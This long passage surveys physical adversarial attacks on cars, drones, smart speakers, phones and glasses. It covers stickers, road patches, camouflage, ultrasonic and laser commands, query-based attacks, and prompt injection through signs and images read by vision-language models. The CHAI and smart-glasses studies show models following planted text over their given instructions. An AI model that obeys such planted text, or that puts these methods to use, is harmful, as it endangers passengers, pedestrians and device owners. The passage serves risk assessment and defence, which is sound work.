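The attack transferred well indoors but lost half its effect outdoors, so a supplier who tests transfer only in a laboratory may badly misjudge the risk on a road. The outdoor results also undermine the majority vote that Lu's team had proposed, because YOLO missed the stickered sign in more than half of the pictures. A tracker that needs only a few matching detections might still have confirmed the sign, depending on when the successful detections came, which can't be determined from a percentage. Eykholt and colleagues had not tried the attack on a moving vehicle. They also made stickers that caused YOLO to report stop signs where there were none, but described those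 results as preliminary.

### Lane lines and projected pictures

A lane-centring system steers by the shape of the lane lines its camera detects, rather than by a label. In 2019, researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab put white stickers on a road as false lane lines, and Tesla's Autopilot followed them. This was an appearing attack on a real product, but that stretch of road had no lane markings. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dirty Road Can Attack* that carmakers do not design lane centring for such places.

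Sato's team studied roads with normal markings. Their attack uses a road-surface patch patterned to look like dirt, and leaves the real lane lines visible. They targeted OpenPilot, an open-source lane-centring product, and assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of it, since anybody can obtain and examine the same system.

Misleading the camera in a single picture barely moves the car, because OpenPilot limits how fast the steering can turn. At 45 mph, even an extreme error in one picture moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres before the next picture arrives. To leave its lane on a highway, the car has to drift 0.735 metres, about 2,450 times as far. The attack therefore has to mislead the network in many consecutive pictures, so that the steering angle builds up and the car drifts faster and faster. Each error also turns the car and changes what the camera sees next, so the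 researchers calculated how the view would shift as the car steered and optimised the patch for the resulting sequence of pictures.

An attack counted as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver takes to react to a hazard. In 80 scenarios based on recordings of real drives, at least 97.5% of attacks succeeded, taking 0.9 seconds on average, so even an attentive driver would typically have reacted too late. In a simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck every time.

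They also tested a real car with its automatic emergency braking switched on, and it hit dummy obstacles in all ten trials. However, they injected a trace of the attack into the car's system rather than having its camera respond to a patch on the road. The trials are therefore good evidence that emergency braking may not save a car whose lane detection has already failed, but they provide no evidence that a printed patch would have caused that failure on that road.

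Nassi and colleagues showed in 2020 that an attacker can mislead driver-assistance cameras by briefly projecting images, without touching the road or a sign. The image has to stay long enough for the tracker to confirm an object, but it can disappear before anyone investigates, leaving nothing behind. According to *PHANTOM* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025), this attack works only at night.

Shuvo and Hossain propose a picture painted flat on the road that looks like a solid object only from the height and distance of the car's camera. They tested it in a driving simulator on four detectors that they had not used to design it. The illusion began to work at about ten metres, and each detector reached a 100% error rate somewhere between six and nine metres. They calculate that a car travelling at 30 to 40 mph then has 0.4 to 0.6 seconds left, too little for a safe manoeuvre. Since the road is actually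 clear, the danger is that the car brakes hard with another vehicle close behind. They measured success by counting misread images, and a tracker that waited for several detections would use up part of the remaining time. They have not yet shown that a real camera would see the illusion or that a real car would brake for it.

### Depth, exposure and camouflage in 2026

Some vehicles and drones judge distance with a stereo camera, a pair of cameras side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two pictures, and a distant one in almost the same position. If f is the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the cameras and s the shift in pixels, then

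distance = f · B / s.

To find s, the software must match a point in one picture with the corresponding point in the other. Regular stripes make this ambiguous because every stripe looks like its neighbour. For a hypothetical camera with f · B = 200, a fence 20 metres away produces a shift of ten pixels. If the fence's bars are five pixels apart in the picture and the software matches each bar with the next one along, the measured shift becomes 15 pixels and the fence seems to be about 13 metres away. A mismatch in the other direction gives a shift of five pixels and a distance of 40 metres. The same pattern could cause needless braking or hide how close an obstacle is.

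The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a test by Sara Rampazzi's team at the university and two Japanese universities. They projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle at a controlled test site. An autonomous vehicle's perception system estimated that part of the vehicle in front was closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. A small pattern can be enough to cause this error if it is in the right place. The team tested several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models and found the same weakness in all of them.

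The university's announcement gives no range, camera model or success rate, and the team will not present the study until November. The announcement is good evidence that the effect exists on real hardware, but a manufacturer cannot yet use it to estimate how often its own cameras would fail. Rampazzi stresses that "these things can also happen naturally", as with an ordinary fence, so a manufacturer can justify testing for them on safety grounds even if it is not worried about attackers.

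Pulsing lights create another ambiguity. Many vehicle cameras merge several exposures of different lengths into one picture to capture both a dark tunnel and its bright exit. If a light is on during one exposure and off during the next, the merged picture shows a scene that never existed at any one moment. Engineers know a harmless version of this problem from LED traffic lights that seem to flicker on camera. A test with printed patterns under steady lighting would not reveal this problem.

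Camouflage follows more directly from the stickered stop sign, but it targets a newer kind of network. Many current systems combine pictures from cameras all around the car into a map of features seen from above, called a bird's-eye view (BEV), and detect objects on that map. A patch on one side of a vehicle has little effect on such a system, because other cameras or later pictures show the vehicle from other angles. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead cover the whole vehicle with a pattern optimised so that the part of the map where the vehicle stands looks as it would if the road were empty.

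Attacking the map worked much better than attacking the final detection scores. Lyu and colleagues measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. In simulation, the network they had designed the pattern for scored 0.618 on a normally painted car. A pattern optimised against the final scores lowered this only to 0.564, while one optimised against the relevant part of the map lowered it to 0.191. They had to select that part carefully because the vehicle occupies only about 3% of the map. Optimising against the whole map hardly changed the average precision.

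For the physical test, researchers stuck the printed camouflage onto a full-size Audi and photographed it with a purpose-built rig of six cameras. They collected 150 samples with normal paint and 150 with the camouflage, from various angles and distances. The camouflage hid the car from the network it was designed for in 49.6% of the cases where that network had detected it with normal paint. Against three other networks, the rate ranged from 42% to 64% and averaged 51.18%. The attack therefore worked as well, on average, against networks it was not designed for, probably because all these networks build a similar map. An attacker who knew only the general type of system in a car would have done about as well as one who had its weights.

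Some of the "hidden" cars may still have appeared on the map in slightly the wrong place, because the researchers counted a car as detected only if the network's box overlapped sufficiently with the true one. A driving system might well brake for those. The test used research networks and a camera rig, not a production driving system, and nobody measured whether a vehicle would have collided with the Audi. An attacker also seems unlikely to use the method on a car they are driving, since they would probably be the first person hurt if others could not detect it. A parked car or an abandoned trailer would be a more plausible target.

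### What camera tests miss

A defence against one of these attacks may not work against another, because they enter the perception pipeline at different points. Software that checks road signs for suspicious stickers will not find a sticker on the lens of the car's camera. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) introduced this lens attack as a way to avoid altering each object. A network trained to ignore printed patches may still receive a wrong distance from the stereo software. Rampazzi's team therefore changed how their systems handle repeated patterns instead of simply training the models on more examples of them.

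Lyu and colleagues tested two simple defences, smoothing and compressing the camera pictures. These can wipe out faint digital changes, but the camouflage consists of large areas of colour, which survive. Heavy smoothing raised the detector's score on the camouflaged car from 0.191 to 0.283, still less than half its score on a normal car, and the strongest compression lowered it to 0.113. Athalye's team pointed out that random shifts and rotations of the picture are no better as a defence if the attacker knows about them, because the attacker can include them among the simulated views.

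A tester can at least follow the path of the light and try a change at each stage: the surface of objects, the road, the lighting, the lens, the exposure, and the software that matches or merges pictures from several cameras. This takes far more work than thoroughly testing one kind of patch, and it still covers only the channels somebody has thought of. The dispute in 2017 was about printed signs, so a test plan from that year would probably have left out stereo matching.

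Even within one channel, an average can obscure important differences. Lyu and colleagues simulated their camouflaged car at four distances and in six directions from the observing vehicle, with 40 scenes for each combination. The average precision across all scenes was 0.253. In one direction, it was 0.641 at 15 metres, as high as for a normally painted car, but 0.001 at 40 metres. A tester who tried only 15 metres in that direction would have concluded that the camouflage did not work.

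## How phones, speakers, home cameras and consumer drones are misled

A smart speaker may stand on the same shelf for years, so an attacker has much more time to mislead it than to mislead a vehicle's camera, which passes a pattern on the road within seconds. Owners also connect these speakers to door locks, garage doors and cars, which a false command can then operate.

### Recordings that software and people hear differently

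An attacker can alter a recording so that people hear one sentence and software transcribes another. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) did this to DeepSpeech, Mozilla's speech recogniser. Digital audio is a list of numbers, here 16,000 per second, so an attacker can follow the gradient just as they would with the pixels of a picture.

The extra difficulty is that a recogniser does not choose a single label. DeepSpeech cuts a recording into 50 frames a second and gives every letter a score in each frame, along with the space and a "blank". Software then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks, so that a, a, b, blank, blank, b becomes "abb". Many sequences of frames spell the same phrase. Carlini and Wagner added up the probabilities of all the sequences that spell the phrase t they wanted, and defined the loss L as the negative logarithm of that sum. They then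 looked for a change d to the recording x that would

minimise |d|² + c · L(x + d, t),

where c sets how much a correct transcription matters compared with a quiet change. Whenever the search succeeded, they lowered the permitted loudness of d and searched again, until it failed.

The attack was tested with ten wrong phrases for each of 100 recordings, and DeepSpeech transcribed the exact phrase every time. The added noise was on average 31 decibels quieter than the speech, with a peak about one thirty-fifth as high. The paper compares this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. Hiding a phrase in classical music took louder noise, about a tenth of the music's peak. The attack could also make DeepSpeech transcribe speech as silence, which is a hiding attack.

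The "evil dot com" recording comes from Carlini's website. Buchanan, in *What if self-driving cars can't see stop signs?*, describes it as four seconds of Verdi's Requiem that mislead Google's speech recognition. However, Carlini and Wagner's paper tested DeepSpeech. They had the model's weights and fed it the audio files directly, without a loudspeaker or microphone, so their results are no evidence that a Google speaker in a living room would have obeyed the clip.

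Echoes and noise in a room may make a faint change to a sound ineffective. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) says that people can typically hear the attacks that work through the air. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports a test in which smartphones recorded altered speech from a loudspeaker. The word error rate, which compares the number of wrong, missing and extra words with the number spoken, was 78.23%, against 7.45% for unaltered speech played the same way. The paper calls this an initial validation, based on 100 sentences at one volume. Garbling a sentence is also much easier than making software recognise a chosen command. Attackers may not need to tailor the sound to the sentence. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025), which studies OpenAI's recogniser Whisper, describes attacks in which one short sound, placed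 before a recording, distorts the transcription or suppresses it entirely for most recordings.

Some newer voice assistants use an audio-language model, which takes in sound and text together and can operate other software. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026), researchers made adversarial recordings using two models they could run themselves, then sent them to commercial services based on the same models. On average, the services did what the researchers intended in 52% to 98% of trials, depending on the service and the kind of misbehaviour. The researchers had picked recordings that already worked on their own copies, so these rates measure how often a working attack carries over to another system, not how often a first attempt succeeds. They also sent the recordings as files rather than playing them aloud. On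 a third service, which shared only its sound-processing part with a model they could run, they found it hard to make the model produce a precise web link.

*Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) tested instructions played in a room while the user was speaking. They could work at every distance tested, though the signal generally weakened with distance. One version, tested at two to five metres, was in a foreign language. A household would presumably mistake it for a radio next door, but a multilingual assistant can understand it. As with hidden text in images, an attacker can rely on the model's abilities rather than its errors.

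### Commands as ultrasound and as light

Ultrasound is sound too high for people to hear. Phones and speakers filter it out, but only after the microphone has distorted it. If s is the incoming sound, the microphone's output is roughly

A · s + B · s²,

where B is small. An attacker can make the loudness of an ultrasonic tone rise and fall with a spoken command m, so that s = (1 + m) · cos(ωt), where ω is the tone's frequency and t is time. Squaring this gives (1 + m)² · cos²(ωt). Since cos² averages one half over each rapid vibration, the slowly changing part of the output is B · (1 + 2m + m²) / 2. This contains B · m, a copy of the command at ordinary speech frequencies. The filter removes the ultrasound and lets the copy through, and the speech recogniser correctly transcribes words that nobody in the room heard.

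*DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) tested inaudible voice commands on phones, computers, an Amazon Echo and an Audi, with seven speech recognition systems, and the commands worked on nearly all of them. The maximum range varied from 2 to 175 centimetres. The hardware mattered more than the software. An iPhone 4s carried out commands from 175 centimetres and an iPhone 6s only from four, although both ran Siri. An Apple Watch recognised "turn on airplane mode" every time in office noise, but in only 80% of attempts in café noise and 30% in street noise. In *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), a similar attack succeeded every time on an Android phone three metres away and in 80% of attempts on an Echo at two metres.

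Attackers cannot extend the range just by turning up the volume, because their loudspeaker then distorts the signal and makes the command audible. Another team spread the signal over many loudspeakers and reached 7.6 metres, according to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019). *SUAD* (2025) describes inaudible commands that travel through a table top to the device standing on it. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) reports that sound close to the ultrasonic range delivers instructions to speech-driven language models. The recording devices included an iPhone 14 Pro, so at least some phone microphones still have the weakness nine years after the first demonstrations.

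Microphones also respond to light. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) varied a laser's brightness to match the sound wave of a recorded command, and the microphone produced the same electrical signal as it would for the voice. They think the light both vibrates the membrane and acts directly on the chip behind it.

All 17 products tested accepted commands at close range, including a Google Nest home camera. Two smart speakers accepted them from the far end of a 110-metre corridor, the longest the team could safely use. With a stronger beam, the attack worked on most of the other home devices from at least 50 metres, but on phones only from five to ten metres. An attack counted as successful if the device recognised each test command three times in a row. Recognition fell quickly with distance for a Google Home Mini, which recognised 39 of 40 commands from 20 metres,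 27 of 40 from 25 metres and none from 27 metres.

In a more realistic trial, researchers aimed a light beam from a tower at a smart speaker behind a closed double-glazed window 75 metres away, and the speaker carried out the command. Ultrasound has a much shorter range. But light needs careful aim and a clear path to the microphone, so an owner can prevent this attack by moving the speaker out of sight of the window, though this does not protect against a hidden loudspeaker in the same room.

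### Attack by repeated queries

To make Google's image service label a photo of skiers as a dog, Ilyas and colleagues had to estimate the gradient from the service's answers. The obvious method is to change one value of the picture at a time and measure how the score changes. For a picture of the size they used in the laboratory, a single gradient would take 536,406 queries, and an attack needs many gradients.

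They changed all the values at once instead, using random patterns. If u₁ to uₖ are the patterns, σ is a small number and P is the score for "dog", then the estimate is

g = (1 / 2kσ) · Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ.

Suppose adding one pattern gives "dog" a score of 0.203 and subtracting it gives 0.198. The pattern points partly in the right direction, so the attacker gives it a weight proportional to the difference of 0.005. A pattern that lowers the score gets a negative weight. The sum of the weighted patterns is only a crude estimate of the best direction, but it needs only to be better than chance, because the attacker can correct it at the next step. The researchers used 50 queries per estimate, so their median of 11,550 queries in the laboratory corresponds to 231 steps.

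Google's service was also harder to attack because it returned scores only for its top few labels, which did not include "dog" for a picture of skiers. The researchers therefore started with a photograph of a dog and changed it in small steps towards the picture of the skiers, adjusting it after each step to keep "dog" on the list. They allowed each pixel value in the final image to differ from the skiers picture by up to 10% of the full range, twice the limit in their laboratory tests. The result is therefore more impressive as an attack on a commercial product than as an invisible change.

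If a service returns no scores, an attacker can add random noise to many copies of a picture and count how often the service still returns the wanted label. That count serves as a rough score, but each copy requires a separate query. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker who does get scores needs very little skill. Its program picks a random change, tries it in both directions, and keeps it if it helps. The program takes fewer than 20 lines of code, and it also worked on Google's service.

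Limiting each customer's queries does not protect a home camera that recognises people on the device itself, because an attacker can buy the same model and show it pictures for weeks. The attacker may be able to see only whether the camera has sent an alert, and attacks with so little information need the most queries. At one picture a second, the 2.7 million queries that Ilyas and colleagues needed without scores would take 31 days, and most burglars would find it simpler to cover the lens. The camera's fixed position would help an attacker, since a pattern would have to work from fewer viewpoints than one aimed at a moving car, but the pattern might also have to work in night-time infrared pictures.

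### Faces: imitation and adversarial examples

An attacker can unlock a phone by imitation, using a photograph or mask of its owner. The network may correctly match the face to the owner's, but the phone fails to detect that no live owner is present. In an adversarial attack, the attacker presents their own face with an addition, such as patterned glasses, that makes the network match it to the owner. A better matching network could help against the glasses but might accept a good photograph more readily.

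A reviewer who unlocks a phone with a printed photograph has tested its resistance to imitation, not to adversarial examples. A manufacturer's figure for how rarely a stranger's face unlocks the phone measures neither, because those strangers show their own unaltered faces. Phones that measure depth can reject a photograph because it is flat, but a phone with only an ordinary front camera has less information for detecting one.

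Repeated queries are of little use against a locked phone, because it reveals only whether a face was accepted and normally requires a passcode after a handful of failures. An attacker would have to design the glasses using another network and hope they also fooled the phone. Finding a photograph of the owner is much easier, so a phone maker with a limited budget should protect against imitation first.

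### Drones that follow the wrong thing

Many consumer drones can follow and film a person. The tracking network starts from a reference picture of the person and draws a box around the best match in each new picture. Other software steers the drone to keep the box centred and flies it forward if the box shrinks. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, printed patterns on umbrellas that make the network draw its box around a small part of the umbrella. The drone then flies towards the person as if they had walked away.

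If the box shrinks to a fraction r of its proper height, the drone approaches until that small area looks as tall as the whole person did at first, so

final distance = r · starting distance.

If the drone starts 12 metres away, a box half the proper height brings it to six metres. The box would have to shrink to about a twenty-fourth of the proper height to bring the drone within half a metre, where a person can hit it with the umbrella. The researchers therefore also designed patterns whose effect grows as the drone approaches. They tested both kinds with full knowledge of the tracking network, and carried the drone along the ground instead of flying it. Only the patterns with a growing effect brought it within half a metre, and they did so every time.

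The team then flew three commercial drones ten times each without knowing how their trackers worked. The DJI Mini 4 Pro, which started 12 metres away, came within nine metres, the range of a net gun, in 60% of flights and within six metres in 30%, but never crashed. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir, which follow people from only about two metres, crashed in 60% and 80% of flights respectively. Ten flights per drone is a small sample, so six successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The tests still show that the flaw exists in products on sale, and the team reported it to the manufacturers.

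Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. Its fixed pattern happens to look like a standing person, which suggests that resembling a person may explain part of the effect. In tests on recorded video with four research trackers, fixed patterns scored 33.9% on the team's measure of success, while an umbrella printed with an ordinary photograph of the tracked person scored 36.0%. The main results for the commercial drones include no such photograph, so they do not show how much optimising the pattern contributed.

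Software that checks whether the box moves as a pedestrian's would is not a reliable defence. One such check raised an alarm in 60.7% of cases with the original patterns, but in only 2.8% after Xie and colleagues redesigned the patterns to evade it. They point out that the person under the umbrella may be a stalking victim, since stalkers also use these drones.

### What the maker can ask for, and what it costs

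Voice matching may protect a voice assistant less than its owner expects. In tests that Sugawara and colleagues made public in 2019, Apple's and Google's phones compared only the wake word with the owner's voice, so they accepted a command in a man's voice after a wake word in a woman's. Among 18 synthetic English voices, the team also found one that passed as the registered user on each of four phones and tablets. Smart speakers at the time used voice recognition mainly to personalise their answers. They blocked purchases by unknown voices but still unlocked doors for them.

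Makers were lenient partly because a family speaker has to work for children and guests. A stricter check, applied to the whole command, would more often reject an owner who has a cold or is calling from the next room, and it would still accept a good recording or imitation of the owner.

A liveness check instead tests whether the sound came from a living person. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (2025) proposes doing this by comparing what a smart speaker's microphones record, and lists alternatives that use wearable devices, wireless signals or sonar. A check that reliably rejected loudspeakers would also have stopped the Burger King advertisement. But it would lock out people who need a device to speak for them, unless the maker provided a way around it, which an attacker might also use.

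Comparing what a device's microphones pick up should expose a laser attack, because sound reaches all of them and a narrow beam typically reaches only one. *Sok* (2024), a survey of voice-controlled systems, recommends this defense. However, Sugawara's team had already shown that a wide beam can cover the entire device, though only at shorter range, and warned that this might defeat the comparison.

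Confirmation is more useful for rare and risky commands than for everyday ones. Approving every change of song would be tedious, and people who see too many prompts tend to approve them without reading. A spoken reply may go unheard even when somebody is at home, because an attacker could first order the device to turn its volume down, on some models to zero, as Sugawara's team found. A maker could prevent this by giving security messages a minimum volume, but that would annoy people who need quiet, such as parents of a sleeping baby.

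A spoken PIN stops an attacker who does not know it, if the maker limits the number of guesses. Alexa allowed three wrong attempts before requiring the phone app, which gives an attacker a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN. A popular smart lock connected to Google's assistant allowed unlimited attempts. Each took about 13 seconds, so trying all 10,000 combinations took 36 hours, and a test program eventually opened the door. Anyone within earshot can also learn a PIN that the owner says aloud every day. A random question avoids that problem, but works only if the attacker cannot hear it. Confirmation on an unlocked phone is stronger because it does not depend on sound, but it removes the main benefit of voice control, which is hands-free use.

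Limits on what voice commands are allowed to do can still protect a device when every check on the speaker's identity has failed. Sugawara's team unlocked a Ford and started its engine by voice, but the engine stopped as soon as they shifted out of "park". A Tesla would not start without its key nearby. These limits barely inconvenience owners, who need the key to drive anyway. Makers applied such limits inconsistently. Some systems required a PIN to open the front door but not the garage door, which in many houses also gives access to the interior.

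A drone could have a similar limit, such as a minimum distance that the tracker cannot override. The drone would have to measure that distance without relying on the size of the box, and an extra sensor makes a very light drone more expensive and shortens its flying time.

### Why gadgets are harder to protect than they look

The maker of a smart speaker can improve the speech recogniser on its servers for every customer at once, but it cannot replace the microphones in their homes. A filter in front of the microphone's amplifier would weaken ultrasonic commands, but *MetaGuardian* (2025), which proposes acoustic metamaterials as a defence, points to practical difficulties in modifying commercial microphones and in adding external filters. An opaque cover blocks light, but *Sok* notes that it may also muffle voices. Even if the maker adopts both defences in its next model, people rarely replace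 a speaker that still works, so attackers can keep exploiting the old weakness while enough old devices remain in use.

Updates are uneven because several companies share the work. Google left PIN checks to the makers of locks and other devices, who often lacked security experience, according to Sugawara and colleagues. A household with a speaker, a lock, a garage opener and a connected car relies on four companies. If one stops issuing updates, the other three may not be able to make up for it.

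Cheap products can also support fewer defences. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lightest drones crashed because they lack the tracker checks that the more advanced Mini 4 Pro has. They also judge one published defence for tracking networks impractical because it is too slow to run during flight.

The low stakes of each device make the problem worse. Suppose that one speaker in a million leads to a burglary each year, with a loss of $5,000. The expected loss is half a cent per speaker per year, so even a one-dollar filter would not pay for itself. The maker would also have to pay for the filter, while the household bears the loss. If someone then starts selling an easy attack and the risk rises a thousandfold, the expected loss becomes $5 a year and the filter would have been well worth its price, but millions of speakers are already in use without it. The maker can still remove voice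 unlocking through an update, if those speakers still receive updates and it is willing to disappoint customers who bought them for that feature.

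## Vehicles and devices that follow text they see

Some newer cars, robots and phone assistants use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text or actions. These models can read text in a scene and may follow it as an instruction. If somebody holds up a board with "turn left" on it, the model may correctly describe the board, the street and the people crossing it, and still direct the car left into them. This differs from the failure that stickers can cause when they make a network mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, because there the network's description of the scene is wrong and a better network would get it right.

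This is a form of indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in the material it processes as if its user had given them. Chatbots have the same problem with web pages and documents. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes a robot version, in which the attacker leaves the robot's task unchanged and puts the text on a notice, a label or a wall, where the robot's camera picks it up.

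### Why a model may obey a poster

Let I be the picture and p the instruction that the maker or user has given the model. In outline, the model's answer is

y = F(V(I), T(p)).

V turns the picture into lists of numbers, and T does the same with the words of the instruction, p. F is a language model that takes both and produces the answer. A sentence on a wall reaches F through V and the real instruction reaches it through T, but F processes them in a single calculation, and nothing in the formula gives p priority. A model usually follows p because its training rewarded that, but this is only a tendency, and certain wording on a wall can override it.

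Text can also mislead a model without giving it an order. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, examines how printed words can make a model take an object for whatever its label says. It cites a benchmark on which such labels lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%. A model that relied more on an object's shape than on its lettering would resist false labels. That would not help against an order, which a model can follow without misidentifying anything in the scene. Some texts fall between false labels and orders, such as a sign on a cluttered roof saying that it is safe to land there.

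### The CHAI experiments

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested such signs on models that make decisions for cars and drones. The name stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI"; embodied AI is AI that controls a physical machine. The team, from UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University, assumed an attacker who can query the model and knows the instructions its maker gave it, but does not have its weights.

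The attack has two stages. First, a separate language model proposes short phrases, a program tests them on the target model in pictures of the scene, and the results guide the next proposals until there is a short list of promising phrases. Then a search program varies the phrase and its appearance together and keeps the combinations that work across many pictures, because the attacker, like the maker of the 3D-printed turtle, does not know the exact position from which the camera will view the sign.

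Wording matters most, but appearance matters too. In a drone-landing test on OpenAI's GPT-4o, signs with well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded in 25.5% of cases, and optimising their appearance as well raised this to 72.75%. Signs with an optimised appearance but poor wording succeeded in only 6.3%. The researchers do not fully understand why appearance has this effect, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026).

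The researchers used three tasks. In the first, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one for an emergency landing. The second used DriveLM, a research system that asks a model a series of questions about street photographs and then asks for a driving action. In the third, a drone had to find a particular police car, and the attacker labelled an ordinary car as a police car. They tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, an openly available model small enough to run on the machine itself.

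The university's announcement gives success rates of up to 95.5% for aerial tracking, 81.8% for DriveLM and 68.1% for drone landing. The paper's introduction gives the same figures for tracking and DriveLM but 72.8% for landing. Its main results put tracking lower, at 92.0% for GPT-4o and 92.5% for InternVL. The discrepancies are small, but the detailed results are better to quote. The most informative of these come from pictures the team had not used to design the signs. The table gives the share of answers that matched what the attacker wanted.

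| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving (DriveLM) | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

In the driving task, InternVL gave the attacker's answer a third of the time even with no sign present, so it is less safe than the results with signs alone suggest. Adding the sign raised that rate by about 18 percentage points for InternVL and 80 for GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's better text recognition. A carmaker that switches to a more capable model may therefore get fewer ordinary mistakes but more cases in which the car follows an attacker's sign.

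The team also tried an ordinary patch in the landing task, using a third model. A patch covering 5.5% of the picture raised the attacker's success rate from 0% to 10%, and one covering 64% raised it to 40%. The comparison is loose because the model was different, but a few readable words seem to work better than a very large meaningless pattern.

Most of these rates count models' answers rather than accidents. In a flight simulator, a drone that acted on the model's answers chose between a clear roof and one strewn with debris. It always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed on the debris-strewn roof in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign.

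The researchers also printed signs for a small robotic car in a university building. A second robot blocked its way, so the correct answer was to stop. GPT-4o's output was to proceed in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with a sign on the robot in front, and 92.5% with a sign beside the route. The figures for InternVL were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%. The team varied the lighting and positions and photographed the scene with the car's camera, so the percentages probably refer to photographs rather than collisions. In one case, GPT-4o's explanation included a warning about colliding with the robot ahead, but its conclusion, based on the sign, was that it was safe to move forward.

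Burbano and colleagues got their driving results by digitally adding signs to photographs, and they did not test any production car. A real car would normally have other sensors and software that could prevent the manoeuvre.

### Which cars use these models

Companies have said publicly they use vision-language models in cars on the road. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a system with two parts. One combines camera, LiDAR and radar data for rapid reactions. The other, the Driving VLM, was trained using Google's Gemini and handles rare and complicated scenes. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Waymo's current vehicles use this hybrid. A slide in *ML at Waymo* by Tsui (2026), Waymo's head of machine-learning platforms, lists text prompts among the inputs and text among the intermediate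 outputs.

The Chinese carmaker Li Auto began a full rollout of a driving system with a vision-language model in October 2024, according to Gasgoo's *Li Auto rolls out 'end-to-end + VLM' smart driving system via OTA* (2024). 42HOW's *How Is LI Auto Revolutionizing EV Safety with VLA and AES?* (2025) reports that the company released a vision-language-action model, which also produces driving actions, in August 2025. Its competitor XPeng plans to deliver a similar system worldwide in 2027, with Volkswagen as its first partner in China, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Xpeng and Volkswagen partner for VLA 2.0 autonomous driving system debut*.

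*A Survey on Vision Language Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Jiang, 2025) notes that models added to a conventional system reason about the scene but do not decide what the car does. If a poster misleads one of these models, the damage depends on how much the rest of the software relies on its output. A vision-language-action model does choose the car's actions, so a misleading poster can affect the driving directly unless the carmaker adds a safeguard.

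Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, and that the companies claim these networks have humanlike reasoning. A Waymo executive told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet his company's safety standard. Waymo competes with all three companies, so his opinion is not neutral, but it is a reason to ask any supplier what checks the model's output before it reaches the steering.

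None of this shows how much a sentence on a poster would influence a Waymo or a Li Auto. In Waymo's design, the fast part should still detect a pedestrian whatever a sign says, but outsiders would have to test the car to learn which part it follows when the two conflict, and none of the studies described here includes such a test.

Carmakers have good reasons to want cars that can read text. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a slide deck by Waymo's Vanhoucke, a model answers whether a driver may park in a certain spot at 4pm on Wednesday. *Mapless revolution*, from the trade site Torque News, says that Li Auto's MindVLA can read temporary construction signs and interpret a traffic officer's gestures. This claim is not a test result, but if it is true, anyone with a convincing sign can send the car a message.

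### Hidden instructions for phones and glasses

A phone's assistant may receive instructions that the phone's owner never sees. Many services shrink large pictures before passing them to a model, and shrinking merges neighbouring pixels. The security company Trail of Bits made pictures that look harmless at full size but show readable text once shrunk. In the company's *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the attack worked on Google Assistant on an Android phone, Gemini's website and several other products.

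The most serious result, the theft of a user's calendar data, happened in a command-line tool for Gemini, not on the phone. It also depended on a setting that let a connected service carry out the hidden instructions without asking the user. Trail of Bits advises makers to require confirmation before text in an image can start a sensitive action. It also recommends not shrinking pictures, or at least showing users the version the model will receive. The trick relies on precise pixel values, so the risk probably comes more from pictures people download or receive than from scenes they photograph.

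Smart glasses are exposed to text in the scene. In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed printed instructions in real rooms, took more than 200 photographs with Meta's smart glasses, and gave the photographs to 12 vision-language models, but did not test the glasses' own assistant. In one scenario, a visually impaired wearer asks whether the way ahead is safe, and a sign near a staircase carries an instruction to answer that the ground is flat. This hiding attack conceals the staircase from a wearer who cannot check the answer by looking.

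The signs were much less effective from farther away. The largest model, Qwen3-VL-235B, followed the sign in 66.7% of cases from one metre and 28.6% from 2.5 metres. GPT-4o's rate fell from 26.2% to zero over the same range. Larger models were generally more vulnerable, but the two Claude models were less vulnerable than most. The tests also included signs in Chinese and German, which a wearer may not understand, and signs invisible in ordinary light.

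A model that resists one kind of instruction may follow another. In bright photographs taken within two metres, Claude Sonnet never gave the wrong exit direction but gave false reassurance about stairs in 61.5% of cases. Gemini 3 Flash gave the wrong direction in 53.8% of cases but never gave false reassurance about stairs. Qwen3-VL-235B made both errors every time, although the paper's abstract gives 60% as the highest rate in real settings.

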